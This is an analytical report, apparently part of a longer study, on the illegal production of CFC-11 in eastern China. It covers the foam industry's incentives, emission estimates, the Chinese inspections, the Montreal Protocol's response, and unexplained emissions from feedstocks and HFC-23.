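Foam makers had legal alternatives to CFC-11, but the treaty was also phasing out the one that many of them used. Limits on HCFC-141b began to tighten in 2013. China's figures, which it submitted to the treaty's technical panel and which appear in TEAP (2019), show supplies falling while the foam industry grew:

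| Year | HCFC-141b used (tonnes) | Hydrocarbons used (tonnes) | Polyurethane foam made (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 63,570 | 25,500 | 1,349,800 |
| 2013 | 46,338 | 34,000 | 1,521,100 |
| 2015 | 34,202 | 36,500 | 1,585,400 |
| 2017 | 36,439 | 40,200 | 1,733,900 |

Between 2011 and 2017, use of HCFC-141b fell by 43 per cent while foam output rose by 28 per cent, partly because the government demanded better insulation in buildings. Shao said the rising cost of HCFC-141b had driven some manufacturers back to illegal CFC-11. Fan Jingang, a chemical factory owner in Shandong who said he had given up making foam rather than use illegal chemicals, told the New York Times that "we just can't afford it".

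The few published prices suggest that foam makers saved a modest amount by using CFC-11. One company told EIA that HCFC-141b cost 1,000 yuan (about $150) a tonne more than CFC-11. The technical panel's foam experts saw an offer of CFC-11 at $2,200 a tonne. If both figures are typical, CFC-11 was about 6 per cent cheaper. A business that used 50 tonnes a year would have saved 50,000 yuan, or about $7,500.

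That seems a small reward for breaking the law, and the true difference may have been larger. The company that quoted the price sold white agent, which is about one-fifth HCFC-141b by weight. If it meant the difference per tonne of white agent, the saving per tonne of blowing agent would have been five times as high, about $750.

CFC-11 also made better foam, according to sellers, and a factory could switch to it from HCFC-141b with only slight changes to the recipe. Stephen Andersen, a former EPA official, pointed out that some legal alternatives were cheaper than CFC-11, but small manufacturers seemed unaware of them or unwilling to pay to convert their equipment. The newest alternatives, HFOs, were expensive, and foreign companies controlled the supply.

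The penalties did little to change this calculation. Offenders faced confiscation and fines of 5,000 to 1 million yuan ($750 to $150,000). At the lower price gap, the business in the example would have recovered the minimum fine in about five weeks. Producers had more to gain. At the distributor's price of $2,200 a tonne, the Shandong plant's 1,100 tonnes would have sold for about $2.4 million, and the maximum fine was 6 per cent of that. The plant probably received less, but it also avoided the cost of disposing of its waste properly.

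Substitutes had made the ban on CFCs affordable for most of the world. Chinese foam makers had access to them too, but a small firm could still save money by using banned CFC-11. The treaty's limits on HCFC-141b, one of the substitutes, increased the saving.

### How much CFC-11, and how producers could have made it

In 2018 the parties asked the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) to investigate possible sources of the emissions. Its task force first calculated how much CFC-11 foam and equipment made before 2010 should have released each year. None of its scenarios matched the emissions after 2012, even with extreme assumptions about leaks and demolition. The task force then estimated that it would take 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of new CFC-11 each year from 2013 to 2017 to make up the difference, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Summaries of presentations by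 members of the assessment panels*.

The panel's estimate is higher than the 29,000 to 52,000 tonnes implied by a 13,000-tonne increase in emissions, because the panel measured the excess against the expected decline rather than the average for 2002 to 2012. The estimate also covers the whole world, not only eastern China.

The panel reached its conclusion about the use of the new CFC-11 largely by elimination:

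- Air conditioning and refrigeration: only a small number of large cooling machines still ran on CFC-11.
- Spray cans: hydrocarbon propellants cost much less.
- Flexible foam, such as cushions: makers already had a very cheap blowing agent, methylene chloride.
- Closed-cell foam, the rigid kind used for insulation: demand was growing, HCFC-141b was scarce and expensive, and switching back was easy.

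Closed-cell foam also explains why production had to be several times larger than the extra emissions. The panel calculated that for every 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 that escapes during manufacture, at least 3,000 tonnes stays in the sealed bubbles.

The task force considered 22 ways of making CFC-11. The likeliest ones start with carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride:

$$\mathrm{CCl_4 + HF \rightarrow CCl_3F + HCl}$$

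The reaction first produces CFC-11, which can react with more hydrogen fluoride to form CFC-12 if it stays in the reactor. The panel thought CFC-12 could make up as much as 30 per cent of the output. Based on molecular weights, each tonne of CFC-11 requires about 1.12 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride. Making 40,000 tonnes of CFC-11 with no CFC-12 would take about 45,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, and making 70,000 tonnes alongside 30,000 tonnes of CFC-12 would take about 117,000 tonnes. The panel gave a range of 45,000 to 120,000 tonnes.

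Factories that make chloroform and dichloromethane inevitably also produce some carbon tetrachloride. TEAP estimated that up to 305,000 tonnes was potentially available worldwide in 2016 after existing local commitments, and that only China had enough spare capacity at these factories to support large-scale CFC-11 production.

The panel considered two kinds of plant most likely. One was a large existing HCFC-22 or HFC-32 factory, which could make CFC-11 with its spare capacity, though the panel's final report played down HCFC-22 factories because inspectors already monitored them. The other was a "micro-scale" plant with minimal equipment, making 100 to 2,000 tonnes a year of low-grade CFC-11 that was good enough for foam. Making the whole amount would have taken between 36 and 64 plants the size of the Shandong one, and the panel thought small plants were unlikely to be solely responsible.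 Yet the producers that investigators and officials described were mostly small, hidden and mobile. The panel inferred the larger plants from the tonnage and had no direct evidence of one.

A later estimate in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *CFC-11* put the start of undisclosed production at about 2007, the year China announced that it had stopped making CFCs. It put production at 10,000 to 40,000 tonnes a year until 2012, and the total by 2019 at between 320,000 and 700,000 tonnes. If production began that early, the shortage of HCFC-141b from 2013 only helped an existing black market to grow. The earlier start also partly answers Sherry's objection, since the industry would have had several years to build up.

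### The Chinese inspections

The Chinese government acknowledged illegal production but disputed its scale. It told UNEP in 2019 that it had found 14 cases of illegal CFC-11 production between 2010 and mid-2018 and had destroyed 84 tonnes.

After EIA published its findings, officials investigated 19 foam companies. According to a letter from the Chinese embassy in London, described in EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, they found no CFCs at 12 and CFC-11 at one, while six cases remained open. They had also caught two producers, which Feng places in Henan and Liaoning provinces. In August the environment ministry reported that inspectors had visited 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 at ten, and seized 129.9 tonnes of it along with 177.6 tonnes of raw materials.

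EIA had heard admissions of CFC-11 use from 18 of 21 companies, while inspectors found it at fewer than one in a hundred. Some sellers may have been boasting, but the inspections followed weeks of international publicity, and companies had told EIA that they received warnings and hid their materials. A clean inspection in August 2018 is therefore weak evidence about what a factory was using in 2017.

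In May 2019 a ministry spokesman said investigations had found no large-scale illegal use of CFC-11 in foam, and that the China Polyurethane Industry Association did not accept the new study of eastern China. Yao Bo, a researcher at the China Meteorological Administration, said the study's estimate could be off by nearly 50 per cent. The study's published estimate was an increase of 7,000 tonnes, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes, or 43 per cent.

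Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University, argued that the market was too small to absorb so much CFC-11. According to Caixin's account of his argument, a tenth of the chemical escapes, so 7,000 tonnes of extra emissions would mean 70,000 tonnes of use. That is more than China's production quota for HCFC-141b, which is just over 60,000 tonnes.

The argument depends on the escape rate. If 25 to 45 per cent escapes during production and foam making, as Chipperfield and colleagues estimate, the same emissions require only 16,000 to 28,000 tonnes of CFC-11. If white agent contained the same proportion of CFC-11 as it does of HCFC-141b, that amount would make 80,000 to 140,000 tonnes of white agent, compared with about 780,000 tonnes from the legal blowing agents that China reported for 2017. CFC-11 would have had 9 to 15 per cent of the market. Most small companies could still have been using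 it, because large appliance makers account for much of the foam. But that share does not support the sellers' claim that CFC-11 dominated the industry by volume.

The quantities that inspectors found remain far below any of these estimates:

| | CFC-11 (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Destroyed by Chinese authorities, 2010 to mid-2018 | 84 |
| Seized in the August 2018 inspections | 129.9 |
| Made by one Shandong company, November 2011 to October 2012 | 1,102 |
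| Yearly use implied by the rise in eastern China | 16,000–28,000 |
| Yearly global production estimated by the panel | 40,000–70,000 |

Seizures measure what was in storage on the day of a raid, so they should be much smaller than a year's use. If every user had kept one week's supply, the total stock behind the rise in eastern China would have been only 300 to 540 tonnes, so 130 tonnes is a substantial find. The authorities never accounted for the production, which is harder to explain. Even if the true increase in eastern China was only 4,000 tonnes, the bottom of the study's range, it would have required at least 9,000 tonnes of new CFC-11 a year, the output of about eight plants like the one in Shandong running at the same time.

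Most of the undisclosed production is still unaccounted for. The amounts destroyed and seized, plus the Shandong company's output, come to about 1,300 tonnes, less than half of one per cent of the smallest estimate of undisclosed production up to 2019. Emissions from eastern China fell after the crackdown, which makes it more likely that officials were pursuing the right industry. In its account of the episode, UNEP does not name the companies that made the rest of the CFC-11.

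## How the CFC-11 emissions fell and how the treaty bodies responded

In February 2021, two studies in *Nature* reported that global CFC-11 emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. China had tightened its enforcement by then, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol had adopted two decisions about the emissions, neither of which found a country in breach.

### From the first rise to the fall

The last column counts from January 2013, the start of the year in which emissions began to rise.

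| Date | Event | Time since previous event | Time since January 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Montzka and colleagues submit their paper | – | 4 years 10 months |
| May 2018 | *Nature* publishes it | 6 months | 5 years 4 months |
| June 2018 | First evidence from Chinese factories | 1 month | 5 years 5 months |
| November 2018 | Parties adopt their first decision | 5 months | 5 years 10 months |
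| May 2019 | Rigby and colleagues trace about half of the rise to eastern China | 6 months | 6 years 4 months |
| November 2019 | Parties adopt their second decision | 6 months | 6 years 10 months |
| December 2019 | First full year with emissions back near their 2008–2012 level ends | 1 month | 6 years 11 months |
| February 2021 | *Nature* publishes the evidence of the fall | 14 months | 8 years 1 month |

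The first step took by far the longest. Montzka and other scientists described the uneven decline of CFC-11 at two conferences in 2016, but they were still asking whether changes in the winds could explain it. Within about a month of their paper's publication, journalists and campaigners had found companies that admitted using the gas. Tracing the emissions to eastern China took almost another year, although the Gosan station had been recording larger spikes since 2013.

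### How far emissions fell

NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) summarises both studies. Stephen Montzka's team used data from the two global networks, and Sunyoung Park's team used the stations at Gosan and Hateruma. They estimated these yearly emissions:

| Period | Global (Gg) | Eastern China (Gg) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
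| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18 ± 6 Gg between 2018 and 2019. Uncertainty about how long CFC-11 lasts in the atmosphere affects this change much less than it affects the yearly totals. In eastern China, emissions in 2019 were 10 ± 3 Gg below their 2014–2017 average. Most of that fall was in Shandong and Hebei, the provinces where emissions had risen most.

The fall is also visible in the concentration of CFC-11, which had been dropping by only about 1.1 ppt a year. Chipperfield and colleagues report a drop of 1.6 ppt between 2018 and 2019, and a rate of 2.3 ppt a year by late 2019 and early 2020, the fastest since measurements began. The single-box formula, with a concentration of 226 ppt and a lifetime of 57.5 years, turns these rates into yearly emissions:

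$$24 \times \left(-1.6 + \frac{226}{57.5}\right) \approx 56 \text{ Gg}, \qquad 24 \times \left(-2.3 + \frac{226}{57.5}\right) \approx 39 \text{ Gg}$$

The published figure for 2019 lies between the two. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres also narrowed, from 2.9 ppt to 2.1 ppt. In the autumn of 2019, CFC-11 at Mauna Loa no longer rose and fell with other pollutants from Asia. The pandemic cannot explain any of these changes, because it did not slow the economy until 2020.

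Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30 per cent of the global fall, similar to its share of the rise. Nobody has identified where the rest came from. The two studies also differ on timing. In 2018 eastern China's emissions were already partway down, according to NOAA, while global emissions were still as high as in the previous four years. Emissions elsewhere may have risen that year, but the difference could also be within the margins of error.

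### Evidence from carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12

CFC-11 that leaks from old foam is chemically identical to CFC-11 from a new factory. Two other chemicals help to distinguish between these sources. A plant that makes CFC-11 loses some of its raw material, carbon tetrachloride, to the air, and it usually produces some CFC-12 as well. Chipperfield and colleagues give the estimates by Park's team for eastern China, in gigagrams a year:

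| | 2011–2012 | Middle years | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tetrachloride | 6.0 ± 1.4 | 10.9 ± 2.0 (2014–2017) | 6.2 ± 1.4 (2018–2019) |
| CFC-12 | 3.0 ± 1.2 | about the same until 2016 | 0.8 ± 0.9 (2017–2019) |

Carbon tetrachloride emissions rose and fell much as CFC-11 emissions did. CFC-12 emissions never rose, but they should have been declining as old refrigerators and air conditioners leaked their gas or were scrapped. Park's team suggested that CFC-12 from secret factories had made up the difference until 2016. The sudden drop afterwards also fits factory closures better than old equipment, which would normally run out of gas gradually.

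The rise in carbon tetrachloride emissions fits the estimated amount of CFC-11 production less well than it fits the dates. Park's team estimated that eastern China made 118 Gg of unreported CFC-11 from 2013 to 2018, with a range of 74 to 165 Gg. The central estimate works out at about 20 Gg a year, which would take some 22 Gg of carbon tetrachloride. The treaty's technical panel expected at most 5 per cent of this raw material, or 1.1 Gg, to escape during production, but carbon tetrachloride emissions rose by 4.9 Gg. Crude plants may have leaked more than the panel assumed. Some of the increase may also have come from the factories that supplied the carbon tetrachloride, or from unrelated industries, since many processes emit it. The rise is therefore better evidence of when CFC-11 was produced than of how much was produced.

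### Did publication end the production?

The scientists who detected the problem said that emissions resumed their decline after China cracked down on production, according to McKenna's news article *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. Readers could easily conclude that the 2018 paper led to the crackdown and that the crackdown ended the production.

Emissions of the other two chemicals cast doubt on this sequence. In eastern China, CFC-12 emissions dropped after 2016 and carbon tetrachloride emissions from about 2017, one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. The CFC-12 drop began before Montzka and colleagues had submitted their paper. Production in the region was therefore probably declining before the outside world knew about it.

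Emissions of CFC-11 can continue after production stops, because more of the gas escapes when foam makers use it than when factories make it. But stockpiles are unlikely to explain a delay of one to two years between the end of production and the fall in emissions. If foam makers in eastern China were using about 20 Gg a year and all production had stopped, they would have needed 20 to 40 Gg in storage to last that long. Chinese inspectors seized about 0.13 Gg in August 2018.

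Production may instead have declined gradually, or moved to places such as Inner Mongolia, outside the area that Gosan and Hateruma could monitor. Producers might also have changed their process to avoid making CFC-12, but that would not explain the fall in carbon tetrachloride. Shandong had been closing illegal plants before 2016, so local enforcement could have started the decline, but no study has shown that it did.

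Publication may still have helped to end the use of CFC-11. Global CFC-11 emissions were as high in 2018 as in the previous four years, then fell by about a quarter in 2019, after Chinese officials had inspected more than a thousand companies. Global CFC-12 emissions also fell by 38 ± 15 per cent in 2019, to 21 Gg, according to Chipperfield and colleagues. Nearly all of that drop of about 13 Gg must have happened outside eastern China, which was emitting less than 1 Gg by then. Most plausibly, publicity and inspections hastened the end of a trade that was already shrinking in eastern China, though how much they contributed is uncertain.

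### The damage to the ozone layer

Chipperfield and colleagues used atmospheric models to estimate how the excess emissions of 120 to 440 Gg up to 2019 will affect the ozone layer. For every 1,000 Gg of extra emissions, ozone takes about 3 years longer to return to its 1980 level globally, and 4 to 7 years longer over Antarctica. Applied to the actual excess, this gives:

| | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
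|---|---|---|
| Global delay | 0.12 × 3 ≈ 0.4 years | 0.44 × 3 ≈ 1.3 years |
| Antarctic delay | 0.12 × 4 ≈ 0.5 years | 0.44 × 7 ≈ 3.1 years |

The extra ozone loss should peak at about 0.1 per cent globally and 1 per cent over Antarctica in September. It would have been far greater if the emissions had continued. An earlier assessment found that with continued emissions of 67 Gg a year, ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine would have taken about 7 years longer to return to 1980 levels over the middle latitudes and 20 years longer over the poles.

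These delays reflect only the CFC-11 emitted by 2019, and much of the new production is still in foam. Park's team estimated that eastern China's bank was 75 Gg larger in 2019 than before 2013 (range 46 to 112 Gg). NOAA's estimate of the addition to the global bank is 90 to 725 Gg. The global range is much wider because it depends on how much CFC-11 the world would have emitted without the secret production, and on how much escaped while factories made the gas and the foam.

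Chipperfield and colleagues expect this foam and other effects of the episode to add 60 to 200 Gg to emissions between 2020 and 2060. At the same rate of 3 years per 1,000 Gg, that would delay global recovery by a further 0.2 to 0.6 years. It would also warm the climate as much as 0.3 to 1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would. The excess emissions up to 2019 had roughly twice that effect.

### Measurements since 2020

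The return of emissions to the 2008–2012 level does not prove that secret production had ended, because emissions from the bank should have declined in the meantime. NOAA estimated that global emissions in 2019 were 2 to 24 Gg higher than they would have been under compliance. Foam already made with illegal CFC-11 would account for some of that excess even if every secret plant had closed.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, analysed 6,814 measurements of CFC-12 taken at three Chinese stations in 2024. They estimate that China's CFC-12 emissions fell 72 per cent, from 12.7 ± 2.2 Gg in 2016 to 3.6 ± 0.8 Gg in 2024, and describe this as evidence of a successful phase-out.

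The drop averages about 15 per cent a year. Global CFC-12 emissions fell by about 12 per cent a year between 2000 and 2009, so a shrinking stock of old equipment could explain much of the Chinese decline. The result is good evidence that China has no large new source of CFC-12, but it cannot show when secret production ended. The 2016 figure is about four times what Park's team found for eastern China. The two teams used different data, but the gap suggests that most of China's CFC-12 emissions came from provinces that the stations at Gosan and Hateruma could not monitor.

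China accounted for 22.6 per cent of the world's CFC-12 emissions in 2024, which implies a global total of about 16 Gg. Scientists have not attributed the rest to any country. For most countries they have no estimates based on air measurements, and for the others the data are from before 2022.

High emissions are not always a sign of cheating. The science magazine Eos described an earlier study in which China's measured CFC-12 emissions for 2011 to 2020 were more than eight times the inventory estimates. Ma and colleagues compiled a new inventory that largely removes the discrepancy. If the new inventory is right, the older ones left out much of the gas.

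### Two decisions that named no country

The parties first responded at their meeting in Quito in November 2018, six months after the discovery became public. In UNEP's *Decision XXX/3*, they expressed "serious concern" and asked their scientific and technical panels for reports on the emissions and their possible sources. They also asked every party to enforce the phase-out and to tell the Secretariat about any "potential deviations from compliance" that could have contributed to the emissions.

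By the next meeting, in Rome in November 2019, scientists had publicly identified eastern China as a major source. The negotiations are described in IISD's *31st Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2019), from a research institute that reports on environmental talks. China told the other parties that it was:

- amending its legislation on ozone-depleting substances
- sending out more inspection units with monitoring equipment
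- giving local teams the laboratories they needed to test for banned chemicals
- drawing up a plan to monitor the air

The United States asked whether China had corrected its production reports to include the illegal CFC-11, and what China had done about the companies that used it. Japan warned that the emissions had called the treaty's credibility into question. The delegates spent most of the last day on the text and argued at length about whether to name a country.

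The final text, UNEP's *Decision XXXI/3*, names no country and refers to China only indirectly. The parties thank governments for the information they have supplied and single out, by number, a document in which China described its own monitoring and management. They also ask any party that learns it has exceeded its CFC-11 limit to explain the circumstances to the Secretariat "without undue delay", which relies on governments to report themselves.

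Other parts of the decision deal with weaknesses the case exposed. The parties encouraged governments to consider banning the use of CFCs, which the treaty does not forbid, and urged them to stop companies from diverting feedstock into illegal CFC-11. They asked the technical panel to study how producing carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride relates to the emissions. They asked the scientific panel to look for gaps in air monitoring and for ways to alert the parties to preliminary signs of a problem. Such alerts could shorten delays like the nearly five years that passed before the first paper was ready.

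Finally, they invited governments to share any CFC-11 measurements. Chinese researchers had been collecting weekly air samples at seven sites since 2010, according to Chipperfield and colleagues.

### Whether anyone was in breach

China's limit on CFC-11 production had been zero since 2010, apart from narrow exceptions, and production at illegal plants counts towards it. The 1,100 tonnes that one Shandong company made in 2011 and 2012 appear to exceed the limit on their own.

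Yet the president of the Implementation Committee told the Rome meeting that all parties were in compliance, IISD reports. The meeting also confirmed China as a member of the committee for two years from January 2020. The Secretariat had written a paper on possible ways to deal with illegal production, but the parties put off discussing it until the following year. By 2025 they had still not defined secret production as a compliance issue.

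NOAA argues in its fact sheet that the bodies that inform the parties detected a problem and that "positive change resulted". The head of the Secretariat also praised China's efforts. The emissions fell without a formal accusation, and there is a practical case for not making one. Only the Chinese authorities could inspect and close the workshops, and an accusation might have made them less willing to accept the evidence or share their own.

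Critics can point to North Korea, whose trade in HCFCs the parties suspended in 2025 because of 24.77 weighted tonnes that it had itself reported making. Eastern China's unreported production of CFC-11 was about 20,000 tonnes a year, some 800 times as much, but led to no formal case. On this record, a government is safer from penalties if it leaves illegal production out of its reports than if it admits to a much smaller breach.

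The fall in emissions is weaker evidence for quiet diplomacy than it first appears, because production in eastern China had probably started to decline before the parties learned that CFC-11 was being made there. The criticism of the procedure is better supported, although it doesn't show that a formal finding would have ended the emissions sooner. Such a finding might have forced China to correct its production figures and account for the missing CFC-11. Delegates in Rome called the case a "litmus test" of the treaty's ability to resolve compliance problems, but the decision they adopted left it to each government to say whether it had such a problem.

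## Emissions the ban permits or overlooks

The stations that exposed secret CFC-11 production also detect emissions that break no rule. Factories still lawfully make ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstock for other products, and some of these chemicals escape. Other gases escape as by-products or come from sources nobody has identified. Feedstock leaks alone could delay the ozone layer's recovery for longer than the illegal CFC-11 did.

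### How much feedstock leaks

The parties left feedstock out of the treaty's limits because they assumed very little would escape. In 1994 the technical panel estimated that well-designed, well-managed plants lost about 0.5 per cent of production. It also expected total losses to fall because factories would soon stop using carbon tetrachloride, then a major feedstock, to make CFC-11 and CFC-12.

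The current estimate is about seven times as high. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, use 3.6 per cent for most feedstocks and 4.3 per cent for carbon tetrachloride. The 3.6 per cent is the sum of losses during production (2.5 per cent), distribution (0.5) and conversion into the final product (0.6). It agrees with an earlier estimate of 2 to 4 per cent, calculated by dividing global emissions, inferred from air measurements, by the production that countries had reported.

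The method based on air measurements attributes emissions to feedstock when nothing else explains them, so it would count emissions from any secret production of these chemicals as leakage. Something similar happened with carbon tetrachloride. Its emissions stayed at tens of thousands of tonnes a year after 2010, and a 0.5 per cent leak rate, by-products of PVC manufacture and old landfills could not together explain them all. Researchers accounted for the rest by raising the assumed leak rate.

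### Growth in use and the delay to recovery

Reported feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, although the panel had expected it to decline. Some of the demand comes from the treaty's own substitutes, because factories use carbon tetrachloride to make HFOs, which replace HFCs. Plastics account for much of the rest. HCFC-22 is the raw material for PTFE, the non-stick coating, and HCFC-142b for a plastic used in electric car batteries.

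Reimann and colleagues projected emissions under three leak rates, with the same growth in feedstock use in each. The figures include leaks from old equipment and weight each gas by its ozone-depleting potential:

| Leak rate from 2024 | Emissions in 2050 (Gg of CFC-11 equivalent) | Return to 1980 level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 2065 |
| 0.5% | 30 | 2066 |
| Current estimates | 63 | 2073 |

Leakage at the current rate would therefore cause a delay of 7 years (range 6 to 11) compared with the 0.5 per cent case. The dates are for ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes. Ozone itself should recover earlier over most of the globe.

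In these projections, the leak rate matters more than growth. With the same growth in use, a leak rate of 0.5 per cent would cause a delay of only one year. But emissions also rise with use. For every 100 tonnes of feedstock that factories used in 2000, they used 263 tonnes in 2024. A 0.5 per cent leak from the 2000 amount would have released half a tonne, while a 3.6 per cent leak from the 2024 amount would release 9.5 tonnes. The projections also assume that growth in several of the main feedstocks stops after 2034. If all feedstocks kept growing at the past decade's rate until 2050, the delay would be well over ten years.

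However, total tonnage poorly measures the damage. In July 2026 the treaty's experts told the parties that growth since 2020 had come mainly from chemicals such as HCFC-22, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). One tonne of carbon tetrachloride does as much harm as 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 by the treaty's weights, so reducing carbon tetrachloride leaks would do the most to shorten the delay.

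The leak rate for halon-1301, a fire-extinguishing gas also used as a feedstock for medicines and insecticides, is still in dispute. The technical panel has discussed a figure of 26 per cent, but Reimann and colleagues found no conclusive evidence for a rate that high and used 3.6 per cent. If the higher figure is right, recovery would take four years longer.

The official forecast for a return to the 1980 level had already moved from 2049 in a 2006 report to 2066 in the 2022 assessment, according to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*. Lawfully produced chemicals, revised modelling assumptions and new estimates of how long the gases last each explain part of that change.

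### Five minor CFCs

Western and colleagues reported in 2023 that emissions of five less common CFCs rose between 2010 and 2020, the decade after the global ban. They linked three, CFC-113a, CFC-114a and CFC-115, to the manufacture of HFCs. The other two, CFC-13 and CFC-112a, had no known use that could explain the increase.

Some factories make the refrigerant HFC-134a from CFC-113, which they convert first into CFC-113a and then into CFC-114a. Some of the gas can escape at each step. Reimann and colleagues assume that about 30 per cent of the CFC-113 made in 2023 was used this way. CFC-115 is an unwanted by-product of making another refrigerant, HFC-125, and its emissions amount to an estimated 0.8 per cent of HFC-125 production. No manufacturer uses CFC-115, so factories could separate and destroy it.

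*Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* points out that whether such emissions are suspicious depends on how much the permitted sources emit. The Kigali Amendment offers a partial test of whether HFC production explains emissions of the three linked CFCs, which should fall as countries cut HFC production. If they do not fall, the explanation is incomplete.

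That test does not work for CFC-13 and CFC-112a, because nobody knows which industry to compare them with. These gases seem more likely to be unrecognised by-products than the output of a secret factory, since they have no obvious market, whereas CFC-11 had thousands of potential buyers in the foam industry.

### Gases outside the treaty

Some ozone-depleting gases have no limits, including dichloromethane, the industrial solvent that helped scientists recognise Asian pollution at Mauna Loa. Hossaini, Chipperfield and colleagues warned in *The increasing threat to stratospheric ozone from dichloromethane* (2017) that its concentration was rising rapidly. Emissions from China caused most of the growth between 2011 and 2019, according to *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations*. If global emissions stayed at their 2019 level, Antarctic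 ozone would recover about 5 years later than with no dichloromethane. Continued rapid growth would delay recovery by 17 to 30 years, but growth had already slowed by 2019.

Nitrous oxide, which comes mostly from agriculture, now does more harm to ozone than any other gas that people emit. In July 2026, Lesotho proposed that the parties have their experts assess nitrous oxide. It later withdrew the proposal but may raise the issue again.

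### HFC-23, the by-product factories must destroy

Over a century, HFC-23 warms the climate 14,700 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Chemical plants produce it as a by-product when making HCFC-22 from chloroform, because some of the chloroform takes up too much fluorine. It amounts to 1 to 4 per cent of the HCFC-22. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to destroy it "to the extent practicable" from 2020, or from the date they ratified if that was later.

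Their reports suggest that they destroy nearly all of it, but air measurements show otherwise. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, give these figures for 2023, from which the total generated and the expected emissions follow:

| | HFC-23 in 2023 (Gg) |
|---|---|
| Generated, according to countries' reports | about 24 |
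| Reported as destroyed or used as feedstock | 23 |
| Emissions expected from reports | about 2 |
| Emissions calculated from air measurements | 14.2 ± 0.7 |
| Unexplained gap | 11.4–12.8 |

The gap has the same warming effect as roughly 170 to 190 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Including every other known source hardly narrows it. The technical panel puts emissions from all known sources at 1.6 to 3.7 Gg, and chemical reactions in the air add at most 0.2 Gg.

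Reported and measured emissions of HFC-23 differed by an average of only 0.7 Gg a year from 1995 to 2014. For part of that period, a UN climate programme paid for and verified the destruction of the gas. The gap began to widen in 2015 and reached about 15 Gg within five years. Over those years, a few developing countries reported destroying over 15 Gg more each year, but emissions did not fall. In 2020, *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* reported that emissions had reached a record in 2018.

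Montzka and colleagues leave two explanations open. Factories may have destroyed less than governments reported, or emissions from an unknown or underestimated source may have grown. The first fits the timing better, because a new source would have had to appear just as reported destruction increased. The technical panel has also found no such source, but neither panel has concluded that the reports are false.

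Factories must have destroyed some HFC-23, or emissions would be much higher. If countries correctly reported how much their factories generated, and the technical panel's estimates for other sources are right, factories destroyed 11 to 13 Gg in 2023, about half of what they generated. Countries reported that factories destroyed 95 per cent.

The gap has narrowed a little. Global emissions fell 16 per cent from their 2018–2019 peak to 2023, although production of HCFC-22 increased. Eastern China accounts for about 80 per cent of the fall since 2019. Montzka and colleagues use estimates from Adam and colleagues (2024), who found from the Gosan measurements that the region emitted 5.6 ± 0.7 Gg in 2023. China had reported 0.9 Gg for the whole country, so eastern China alone accounts for about 40 per cent of the global gap.

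Scientists have not located most of the rest. The regional estimates total 6.1 Gg, which leaves about 8 Gg. Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States also reported generating HFC-23, but no estimates based on air measurements cover them after 2019. They accounted for only 7 per cent of reported generation, or about 1.7 Gg. Even if they had released all of it, more than 6 Gg would have to come from other parts of China, from unreported by-product or from other sources.

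Even an accurate regional estimate would not show whether a country had broken the treaty, because the treaty does not define how much destruction is "practicable". The Multilateral Fund's projects use a standard of 0.1 per cent of HCFC-22 production, which would allow emissions of about 1.2 Gg worldwide, and measured emissions are almost twelve times that.

### How a permitted use can hide a forbidden one

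Smugglers imported new CFCs under the exemption for recycled ones, and lawful production can similarly hide illegal production. Inverse modelling can locate emissions, but it cannot show whether the factory that released them had a lawful purpose.

CFC-11 was an unusually easy case because old foam and equipment were the only large lawful source of emissions. A permitted use would have complicated the search. Suppose factories lawfully make 200 Gg of a chemical as feedstock each year and 2 to 4 per cent escapes. Scientists would expect emissions of 4 to 8 Gg. A secret plant the size of the one in Volgograd, supplying foam makers, would add 1.8 to 3.2 Gg. If lawful leakage were 4 Gg, the total would be 5.8 to 7.2 Gg, still within the expected range.

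Better estimates of either lawful leakage or the bank would narrow that range. Inspectors can also check a plant's records, including how long its incinerator ran, as the Russian closure programme required. Measurements of related gases can also help, as they did in eastern China.

### Proposals and decisions

*More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024) recommends limiting the feedstock exemption to chemicals that have no feasible alternative, and extending the duty to destroy HFC-23 to other emissions from fluorochemical plants. Regulators could start with the 24 production processes that the technical panel has identified as likely to emit more than 1,000 tonnes a year each. A narrower exemption would leave fewer lawful plants to monitor, but it would be costly for manufacturers who depend on these chemicals. A duty to destroy by-products would let production continue, though the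 HFC-23 record suggests that it would need independent checks.

Better reporting is a more modest step. European Union law requires companies that use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstock to report how much they use, hold in stock and emit, including losses in transport and storage. Such reports would help scientists estimate lawful emissions, but their accuracy depends on the companies' honesty unless someone verifies them.

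In 2024 the parties adopted a decision on minimising feedstock emissions and asked for more monitoring of HFC-23 and research into its sources. According to IISD, the mismatch between measured and reported emissions was one of the more contentious issues at their November 2025 meeting. The parties requested further analysis of the HFC-23 mismatch and postponed a decision on feedstock.

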